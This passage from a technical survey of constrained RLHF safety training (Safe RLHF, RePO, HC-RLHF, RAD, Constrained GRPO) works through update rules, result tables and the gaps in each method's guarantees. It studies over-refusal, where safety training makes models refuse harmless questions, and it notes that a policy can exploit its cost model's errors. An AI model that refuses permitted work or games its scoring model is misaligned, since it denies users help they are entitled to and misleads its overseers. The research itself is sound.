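With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty therefore has a coefficient of 0.05 whatever the multiplier is.

The multiplier's rule works on its logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C-d),$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the multiplier is 1, the rate is 0.04 and the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.5. The logarithm rises from 0 to 0.02, which makes the multiplier about 1.02. If the average cost is instead 2 below the limit, the logarithm falls to −0.08 and the multiplier to about 0.92. The cost's share of the total weight changes from 50 percent to 50.5 percent in the first case and to 48 percent in the second.

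Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive without cutting it off at zero. The extra factor of $\lambda$ comes from differentiating $\lambda(\bar C-d)$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$, and it makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With a rate of 0.04 and an excess cost of 0.5, the multiplier takes about 450 updates to go from 0.1 to 1, compared with 45 under the additive rule described earlier. Training could therefore react slowly when harmful responses return after a long stretch of safe ones.

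*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that Safe RLHF also lacks a guarantee for the final policy, the problem described earlier.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model that gave both safe and harmful responses to their prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected and labelled new responses, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. The rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also *red-teamed* the latest model by writing prompts designed to make it misbehave, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

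One such prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then described which weapons would suit different situations. Beaver-v3 declined and suggested sources of help instead.

Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people compare the models' responses in pairs and converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gains correspond to beating Alpaca-7B 89 and 80 percent of the time. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

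The whole procedure worked on this evaluation set, but these results don't show how much the multiplier contributed, because the separate labels, the red-team prompts and the adaptive multiplier all differ from ordinary training, and three rounds give the model more training than one. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so Beaver-v3 had trained on attacks by the same researchers who wrote some of the test prompts.

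### What the separate comparisons establish

Dai and colleagues tried to separate these influences with further runs based on the first round, using GPT-4 to compare each trained model with Alpaca-7B. In one run, annotators gave a single overall preference for the same responses, and the researchers trained with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This result supports combining separate labels with Safe RLHF's training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels because the run changed both.

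The comparison with fixed weights comes closest to isolating the multiplier. It used the same kind of reward and cost scores but trained on

$$R_\nu = r-\nu c$$

with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave better balanced models, but Safe RLHF still did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

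This is surprising because, with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should in theory have the same best policy as Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF could have done better because its multiplier responds to the model's current behaviour during training, long before either method reaches its optimum. The grid could also have missed the best fixed weight, which might lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Training with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value would help decide between these explanations.

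The KL penalty may also have affected the comparison. $R_\nu$ is not divided by $1+\nu$, so a larger weight also makes the total larger relative to the penalty. If these runs used the same $\beta$ of 0.1, rescaling each objective so that the weights sum to 1 gives the following coefficients.

| Weight on cost | Rescaled KL coefficient with a fixed weight | KL coefficient in Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
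| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The runs with large weights could therefore move much further from the reference model, which may explain part of their poor balance. The run with a weight of 1 is the cleanest comparison because Safe RLHF's multiplier also started at 1 in the first round, so both runs began with the same relative weights on reward, cost and KL penalty. The run with its weight fixed at 1 did worse than Safe RLHF, which is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weight helped, though GPT-4 was the only judge and the paper doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs.

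An adaptive multiplier also needs tuning. Dai and colleagues started the multiplier at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds, and raised its learning rate from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round.

In a last comparison, a classifier trained to predict whether a response is safe replaced the cost model, and its raw output served as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less, probably because safety labels alone don't show which of two harmful responses is worse. Rankings do, so they can guide the policy even when every sampled response to a prompt is harmful, while the labels set the zero point used to adjust the multiplier. But the classifier's output may also have a different scale, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of removing the rankings.

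### Why refusals need the reward model

The cost model usually gives a refusal a low cost, whether or not the question was dangerous. Only the reward model's scores push training toward answering, and their share of the total weight shrinks as the multiplier on the cost rises.

The cost model can favour refusals even on harmless questions, because it also ranks safe responses against each other. Suppose an answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −4, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −6. Both are safe, and the answer scores higher as long as the multiplier is below 1.5. Above that, training makes the refusal more likely. A multiplier that has risen because of dangerous prompts can therefore make the model less useful on ordinary ones.

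*SafeSearch* (2025) offers some evidence that a helpfulness reward limits refusals. It trained web search agents with rewards for safety and helpfulness, then tested them on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look risky but should be answered. Agents trained with the full method refused fewer than 15 percent of the prompts. Without the helpfulness reward, the refusal rate more than doubled.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) retrained Safe RLHF for *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* and found that the model refused 21.2 percent of harmless factual questions. Reward Soup, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO and then averages their parameters, refused 18.9 percent. Reward Soup has no multiplier, so Safe RLHF's multiplier can't be the only cause of excessive refusals. Two methods that learn directly from preference pairs,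 without reinforcement learning, refused about 7 percent but were considerably less harmless.

### How Safe RLHF fares in later tests

Most later tests of Safe RLHF come from researchers who propose a competing method, and they may have tuned Safe RLHF less carefully than their own method. These tests generally confirm that Safe RLHF makes a model safer, but their results for helpfulness conflict.

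*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) tested the released Beaver-v1 and also applied Safe RLHF to Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the share of safe responses before and after training, according to two judges, and the change in the average helpfulness reward.

| Starting model | Safe according to the Beaver cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in reward |
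|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% → 90.6% | 23.7% → 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% → 76.7% | 22.0% → 45.9% | −1.20 |

The two judges scored largely different prompts, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, the cost model that rated Beaver-v1 so highly comes from the same first round of Safe RLHF, and a policy can learn to exploit the errors of the model that scores it. GPT-4 rated nearly half of Beaver-v1's responses unsafe, which suggests that the first round alone was far from enough. This does not contradict the figure of 2.45 percent harmful responses, which is for Beaver-v3 on other prompts.

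Liang and colleagues trained three newer models and had GPT-4o rate the responses. Each cell shows the helpfulness rating, then the harmlessness rating. Their own method, Preference Vector, trains models towards and away from each quality and combines the differences between their parameters.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup | Preference Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36, 7.48 | 5.55, 8.65 | 5.64, 7.89 |
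| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94, 8.44 | 5.81, 8.60 | 6.09, 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40, 8.47 | 4.90, 8.70 | 4.97, 7.36 |

Safe RLHF did well on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while on Mistral it produced a safe but unhelpful model. Reward Soup was rated higher than Safe RLHF on harmlessness for all three models and on helpfulness for two. When people ranked responses from four methods, Safe RLHF won 31.8 percent of its comparisons on helpfulness, the lowest share, and 55.0 percent on harmlessness, second to Reward Soup.

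Safe RLHF took 19 hours to train on eight H100 processors, compared with 31 hours for Reward Soup, 4 for Preference Vector and 1 for each of the two methods that train directly on preference pairs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, also criticize Safe RLHF for its many stages, each of which can introduce instability. In their tests on models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Safe RLHF made responses safer but somewhat less helpful than supervised fine-tuning did.

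The most favourable recent result for Safe RLHF comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which trained Llama-3.2-1B and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Safe RLHF had win rates of 79.4 percent for helpfulness and 76.5 percent for harmlessness, compared with 72.5 and 60.7 percent for ordinary PPO. Its average reward was also higher, at 4.05 against 2.78. If PPO maximized that reward alone, it should have scored at least as high, so it was probably undertrained or poorly tuned. The paper calls these language-model experiments preliminary.

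In a more revealing test, the same paper adapted Safe RLHF's way of learning costs to six simulated robot tasks with known true costs. When Lagrangian training used the true costs, it ended below the limit or within 4 percent of it on every task. When it used costs learned from preferences, it exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, by 12 to 35 percent. The multiplier worked in both cases, but the learned model underestimated the rare, very high costs. The same error would be harder to notice with a language model, which has no true cost to check against.

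Researchers continue to build on Safe RLHF despite these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends it with a safety test that a model must pass before release. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the Safe RLHF objective as the standard one for constrained training. Several of these papers also use the released Beaver reward and cost models to score their results, so errors in those models can affect both training and evaluation.

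## What a limit on average cost does not guarantee

Safe RLHF limits the average cost over all prompts and responses. Suppose a model receives 90 harmless prompts and 10 dangerous ones. It answers each harmless prompt very safely, at a cost of −8, and each dangerous one with harmful instructions, at a cost of 10. The average cost is −6.2, which satisfies a limit of 0 and even the stricter limit of −3 from Safe RLHF's later rounds.

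If the harmless answers become even safer, the model can give more harmful ones within the same limit. At these costs, the model could respond harmfully to 44 percent of prompts before the average cost reached 0. If its harmless answers had a cost of −12 instead of −8, it could respond harmfully to 55 percent.

A developer might want any of four guarantees, and this model meets only two of them.

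| Guarantee | Condition | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| Low average cost | The average over all prompts is at most 0 | Met, at −6.2 |
| Low cost on every prompt | The average over responses to each prompt is at most 0 | Not met on 10 prompts |
| Few harmful responses | At most 1 percent of responses have a positive cost | Not met, at 10 percent |
| Confidence about new data | With 90 percent confidence, the average on new prompts is at most 0 | Met, given a large enough test |

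Even a limit on the average cost for each prompt doesn't make harmful responses rare. If the model refused each dangerous prompt 60 percent of the time, at a cost of −8, and responded harmfully the other 40 percent of the time, at a cost of 10, the average cost for each prompt would be −0.8.

### Offsetting between prompts

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* uses the term "safety compensation" for very safe responses that offset harmful ones. Its method, RePO, aims for a cost of at most zero on every single response. Leaving out the KL penalty, it maximizes the average of

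$$R(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, C(x,y)\big).$$

Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, but the positive parts of their costs (0 and 5) average 2.5. Averaging only the positive parts therefore prevents a safe response from offsetting a harmful one. The weight $\lambda$ rises with every violation and never falls, unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

The paper's measurements of Safe RLHF show this offsetting in practice. Beaver-v1 had an average cost of −12.50, far below its limit of 0, yet 9.4 percent of its responses had a positive cost. Each cell of the table shows Safe RLHF's result, then RePO's. Both methods used the same Beaver reward and cost models.

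| | Alpaca-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −12.50, −13.85 | −6.92, −12.43 |
| Safe according to the cost model | 90.6%, 96.1% | 76.7%, 91.5% |
| Safe according to GPT-4 | 51.2%, 72.0% | 45.9%, 68.6% |
| Change in reward from training | −0.71, +1.01 | −1.20, +0.16 |

For Alpaca-7B, the average costs differ by only 1.35, but RePO cut the share of responses with a positive cost by more than half, as we would expect if offsetting was the problem. For Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average, so a Safe RLHF run with a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap.

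The paper proves that its objective is equivalent to the strict requirement, but in the proof $\lambda$ can grow without bound, while the training code caps it. With a finite $\lambda$, a harmful response can still score higher than a refusal. For example, a response with a cost of 2 that earns 5 more reward than a refusal scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is below 2.5. An ordinary language model also cannot meet the strict requirement, because it gives every possible response at least a tiny probability.

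The update rule also differs from the objective. RePO trains on reward and cost for harmful responses but on reward alone for safe ones, so it pushes down the probability of a safe refusal that has a low reward. Refusal becomes more likely overall only if the update pushes the harmful alternatives down harder. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −5, and otherwise complies, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 6. Refusal scores higher under the objective once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.67, but the update makes refusal more likely only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.14.

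### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

A multiplier needs a starting value and a learning rate, and it can oscillate. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace it with a fixed weight on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

Unlike RePO, this method takes the positive part of the average and not of each response, so it does nothing about offsetting. In the example with 100 prompts, the penalty is zero. (In training, the average covers one small batch at a time, so a batch with several harmful responses can still trigger the penalty.)

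The benefit of this penalty is that its weight can be set less precisely. In the earlier problem with a detailed and a cautious answer, no fixed weight on the cost itself could single out the half-and-half policy, but any weight above 0.5 on this penalty does. Below the limit, giving the detailed answer more often raises the reward without a penalty, and above it the penalty outweighs the gain.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The theorem also states that, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ when $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The proof takes for granted that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, $\lambda$ has to be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

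The experiments used a weight of 20 and clipped reward scores at 50. If rewards were near 50, even the original theorem would allow an excess of about 2.5, while costs only range from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore useful only if the actual rewards were much smaller.

The published settings also use limits of −0.4 and −0.5, which no average of scores between 0 and 1 can meet. The minus signs may be a convention in the code. If they are not, the penalty was always active, and the method was a weighted sum with a weight of 20 on cost. Raising the weight to 30 made all the tested responses safe but much less helpful. This is some evidence that the penalty was always active, because a larger weight should change little for a policy already within its limit.

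The most informative experiment varied the cost model and the training objective separately. People judged responses to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which are designed to trick models into harmful behaviour. Each cell shows the share of responses that were safe, then the share that were both safe and helpful.

| Cost model | Lagrangian training | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From Safe RLHF | 57.0%, 47.0% | 67.5%, 62.5% |
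| From Pandit and colleagues | 71.0%, 64.5% | 91.5%, 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points with the first cost model and by 20.5 with the second. An independent safety classifier showed a similar pattern. A run with an ordinary weighted sum and the same weight of 20 would show whether the gain came from the form of the penalty or from its strength.

### Confidence that the limit holds on new prompts

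A developer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* sets aside some prompts before training and uses them for a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, releases the model only if

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; d,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of $m$ test responses and $s$ their standard deviation. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90 percent confidence and a large sample. With 4,000 responses, as in the paper, and a standard deviation of 10, the measured average has to be at least 0.20 below the limit. If the model fails, the algorithm returns no model. The chance that it returns one whose true average exceeds the limit is then at most 10 percent.

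The model in the example with 100 prompts would pass this test easily. Its costs have a standard deviation of 5.4, so 4,000 responses would give an upper bound of about −6.1 on the average cost. The test makes the estimate of the average more certain but doesn't check whether individual responses have high costs.

To make a pass likely, HC-RLHF trains with a stricter constraint, $\bar C + K s \le d$. For each device's batch of 32 responses, the paper's formula gives $K \approx 0.97$, so the average cost has to be almost one standard deviation below the limit. This stricter constraint may explain some of the gain in safety over Safe RLHF. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses to 100 prompts from Llama-3.2-3B models trained with each method, HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 29. It also won on helpfulness, 55 to 30, which a stricter limit alone would not explain.

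In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If its true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4 percent of the time. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model.

The guarantee assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses unless a few extreme costs dominate. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but people looking for weaknesses will send a different mix. The stated confidence also no longer applies if a developer keeps retraining until some model passes on the same test prompts.

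A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without safety labels. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't mean that responses are safe on average, whatever the test's confidence level.

### Rare and severe harms

An average treats one response with a cost of 100 the same as a hundred responses with a cost of 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the level that 90 percent of responses stay at or below. One policy's costs are lower in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if they are no higher at any quantile. The method, RAD, requires

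$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ set which quantiles matter most. For example, putting all the weight on the top tenth targets the average cost of the worst tenth of responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Only the quantiles that improve contribute to this formula. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 0 on 90 percent of responses and 10 on the rest, and a new policy lowers the first cost to −12 but raises the second to 30. With equal weights, the improvement is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, so the policy satisfies the constraint at $\kappa = 10$, the value used in the experiments, even though the cost of its worst responses has tripled. With all the weight on the highest tenth of costs, the improvement is zero and the policy fails the constraint.

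Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their risk guarantee holds only if the worsening at other quantiles vanishes. They expect this worsening to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce that. RAD also pools the costs from all prompts, so a policy can become more harmful on some prompts if it becomes safer on others.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several weightings, using three random seeds for each. For comparison, a model trained using Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 on average cost gave safe responses 93 percent of the time, according to the cost model. The last column compares RAD with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful content, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

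| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| Exponential, rising towards high costs | 96% | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |
| Power, rising towards high costs | 96% | 30.4%, 48.9%, 20.7% |

Comparing distributions therefore did not help by itself, but putting extra weight on high costs seems to have helped a little. The CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between seeds. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost and a lower helpfulness reward than Safe RLHF, while the exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

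### Convergence of the final policy

Guarantees for ordinary multiplier training cover the average of many policies, while developers release the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses this with *optimistic* updates, which anticipate the next step. If $g_t$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit at update $t$, the multiplier responds to

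$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

instead of $g_t$. If the excess falls from 2 to 1, this expression is zero, so the multiplier stops rising before the cost reaches the limit. The effect resembles that of the earlier method that responds to the violation's rate of change.

In the full algorithm, the policy update also uses a prediction of the next step. The paper proves that a bound on how far the latest policy and multiplier are from their optimal values shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets the limit with a margin, and that the algorithm can set the probability of each response directly. For neural networks, the paper proves only that training ends near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

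In a small example with one prompt and two answers, the optimistic updates converged while the ordinary ones kept oscillating. The language-model experiment, on Alpaca-7B, departed from the theory by using ordinary PPO for the policy and correcting only the multiplier. That correction does not always stabilize training. In the earlier two-answer problem with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, where the policy adjusts fully after each update, the ordinary multiplier converges but the corrected one keeps oscillating.

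The experiment also set the multiplier's learning rate to 0.5, more than 12 times the highest rate in Safe RLHF, to make ordinary training unstable. Under these conditions, the optimistic version met the limit and earned more reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. This is evidence that optimistic updates tolerate a badly chosen learning rate, but it doesn't show that they work better than ordinary updates with a well-tuned one.

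### Training fewer models

Safe RLHF trains three models, whereas the method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* trains only two, both language models. The two-model method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The method first uses DPO to train a policy $\pi_r$ for helpfulness alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a reward reveals that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. So if $\pi$ is the optimal policy for $r - \lambda c$, comparing it with $\pi_r$ reveals the cost:

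$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a way to train $\pi$ directly on harmfulness rankings. If $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_s$ the safer one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_h \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)}{\pi(y_s \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

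Suppose $\beta$ equals $\lambda$, and $\pi$ halves the probability that $\pi_r$ gives the harmful response but leaves the safer response's probability unchanged. The implied cost difference is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-thirds chance that an annotator would call the first response more harmful.

This saves memory, especially for a developer who already has a helpful model to use as $\pi_r$, but the second stage has to run again whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. The constant cancels in the loss, so updating $\lambda$ still requires some absolute measure of cost. The loss also divides by $\lambda$, so it is undefined when the limit is loose enough for $\lambda$ to reach zero.

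Like Safe RLHF, the method limits only the average cost. The paper proves bounds on how much reward the policy loses and how far it exceeds the limit. These bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the responses the policy might give, but a variant that collects new comparisons during training removes this dependence. In the paper's experiments, the method did better than SACPO, which applies DPO to one quality after the other, and about as well as SACPO's variant P-SACPO.

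### When the cost model is wrong

Each of these guarantees covers the cost model's scores rather than actual harm. If the cost model gives a harmful response a score of −4, RePO trains on that response's reward alone, and HC-RLHF's test counts the response as evidence that the language model is safe. Adding test prompts reduces the sampling error but does not correct the cost model's mistakes.

If the cost model understates the average cost of the policy's own responses by at most $b$, the true average exceeds the limit by at most $b$. A limit on every response is more fragile because a single large error can break it. RAD's tail weightings depend on the scores of the most harmful responses, but learned cost models underestimated rare, high costs in the robot tests described earlier.

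RAD avoids one of HC-RLHF's problems because its constraint doesn't need a fixed zero for cost. Adding the same constant to every cost shifts the policy's and the reference model's costs equally. But RAD's cost model also learns only from rankings, which leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Changing those constants can reorder the pooled costs and so change the improvement that RAD measures.

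A cost model can also be too strict. When Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses, it classified all 534 harmful ones as harmful, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58 percent, far below the 95.6 percent that Dai and colleagues reported for their first cost model, and the reason for the difference is unclear. A constraint based on such a model would discourage many useful answers.

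Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings. They argue that comparisons increase faster than safety labels and can push a safe response's cost above zero. Their example counts each response's safety label only once, but Safe RLHF's loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. The example fixes the safest response's cost at −0.9. When every comparison includes both labels, the best cost for the second safe response is −0.45, still below zero.

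A developer can avoid relying on the cost model in the final test by having people label the held-out responses. If the labellers find no harmful responses among 1,000, the developer can be 90 percent confident that the model responds harmfully to fewer than 0.23 percent of similar prompts. This puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful responses rather than on the average score, but the bound still depends on the labellers' judgement and on users sending similar prompts.

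## Using a multiplier together with per-group normalization

Safe RLHF used its multiplier with PPO. With GRPO, a developer also has to decide whether to divide by the group's standard deviation before or after combining reward and cost. The simplest choice is to compute $r - \lambda c$ for each response and then standardize the result, as GRPO does with any total reward, but the division changes how strongly the multiplier penalizes cost.

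### How the denominator limits the multiplier

Let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviations of reward and cost within a group, and $Z_r$ and $Z_c$ the standardized scores. The advantage is then

$$A = \frac{\sigma_r Z_r - \lambda \sigma_c Z_c}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_c^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,c).$$

The effective weight of the cost is $\lambda\sigma_c/\sigma$, and $\sigma$ usually grows with the multiplier. The table assumes that the reward and cost are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3.

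| Multiplier | Denominator | Effective weight of reward | Effective weight of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 30.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Raising the multiplier $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 turns the cost from a minor part of the advantage into the dominant one, but the advantage still has a standard deviation of 1. Within this group, the ratio of cost to reward rises tenfold, which matches the Lagrangian. Safe RLHF also divides the total by $1+\lambda$ to keep it from growing.

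GRPO's divisor differs between groups, which distorts the multiplier's effect. If all the responses in one group have the same cost, their advantages have a standard deviation of 1 at any multiplier. A group in which the cost varies can't outweigh that group, however high the multiplier rises. If only the cost varies within a group, a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 10, as with the brevity bonus in the all-correct group. Normalizing after summing can therefore make a small multiplier act too strongly and a large one too weakly.

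*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* differentiates the update with respect to a multiplier. Besides the expected change, the derivative contains a term from the shared denominator. The paper concludes that raising one multiplier also alters the relative influence of the reward and the other constraints, but this can happen only after averaging over groups with different denominators. Within a single group, the extra term is a multiple of the group's entire update, so it changes the group's weight but not the balance among the other terms.

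### Constrained GRPO

The paper's method, Constrained GRPO, uses yes-or-no costs. A cost is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so its average is the violation rate, and a limit of 0.01 allows violations in 1 percent of responses. The method standardizes the reward and each cost separately, then combines them:

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

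The weight on the reward, $\lambda_R$, has the same form with $e^{z_R}$ in the numerator, so the weights sum to 1. When a constraint's violation rate exceeds its limit, training raises $z_k$, which increases that constraint's weight and lowers the others. With one constraint, this gives the same weights as Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$.

In the first test, an agent in a simulated 10-by-10 grid had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The limit on each violation rate was 1 percent. With sum-first normalization, both rates fell almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards their limits and results varied less over five random seeds. In another test, with fixed weights and sum-first normalization, the agent avoided lava almost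 completely at a lava weight of only 0.01, as we would expect if many groups differed only in their costs.

The second test used the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 and a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required 99 percent of planned routes to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and follow the direction of traffic. The table shows the benchmark's overall score, from 0 to 1, on real scenes and on synthetic scenes that require the car to correct its course.

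| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Equal fixed weights, sum-first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Multipliers, sum-first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Multipliers, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| Multipliers, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

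Learned multipliers made a much larger difference than the order of normalization. When the rewards were summed before normalization, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to 1, but compliance stayed below 99 percent during training. The car's progress kept improving even though its weight was close to zero, probably because only the progress reward varies in groups without violations. In those groups, normalizing after summing gives the progress reward full influence even at a weight of 0.01, whereas normalizing each reward separately gives it a hundredth of that influence.

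The third test used the grade-school math task described earlier. The objective was short answers, and the constraints were format, integer answers and correctness. Each cell shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, PPO | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
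| Multipliers, sum-first | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Multipliers, separate | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

The comparison with GDPO is clearest for the smallest model, where Constrained GRPO gained 8.3 points of correctness at about the same length. At 7 billion parameters, it gained 11.9 points but doubled the length, which is the trade-off the constraint specified.

None of these models reached its required correctness of 75, 90 or 95 percent on the test questions. The paper reports that the runs met their requirements in training and describes the drop on the test questions as small, but the largest sum-first model fell 22 points short of its requirement.

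### Rare violations and groups without a cost signal

With yes-or-no costs, the standardized cost of a violation depends on how many other responses in the group also break the rule. The table compares the standardized cost with the cost when only the mean is subtracted, for groups of eight.

| Violations | Standardized cost: violating, compliant | Mean subtracted only: violating, compliant |
|---|---|---|
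| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of eight responses, training pushes a lone violation down 2.65 times as hard as it pushes down each of four violations. Most of that difference comes from subtracting the mean, which gives a ratio of 1.75. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that ratio by 1.51, the maximum that *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives for groups of eight. The effect grows with group size. *Cord* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, leaves out the division partly because of this effect and partly because the standard deviation depends on the response being judged, so dividing by it can bias the gradient.

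Near a strict limit, few groups contain any violation. If every response has a 1 percent chance of being a violation, 92 percent of groups of eight contain none and train on the reward alone. Groups that contain only violations are more worrying, because the penalty is the same for every response whatever the multiplier, so it can't teach the model to prefer one over another. These violations still count towards the measured rate, so they raise the multiplier and increase the penalty on other prompts. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, dealt with this before training by keeping only harmful prompts that produced both harmful and harmless responses in four samples. Of 598 candidates, 130 qualified.

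### Meeting the limit without finding the price

The multiplier still enforces the limit under separate normalization. Its update compares the limit with the unnormalized violation rate, so it settles at a positive value only when the two are equal. But that value no longer equals the rate at which loosening the limit would raise the reward.

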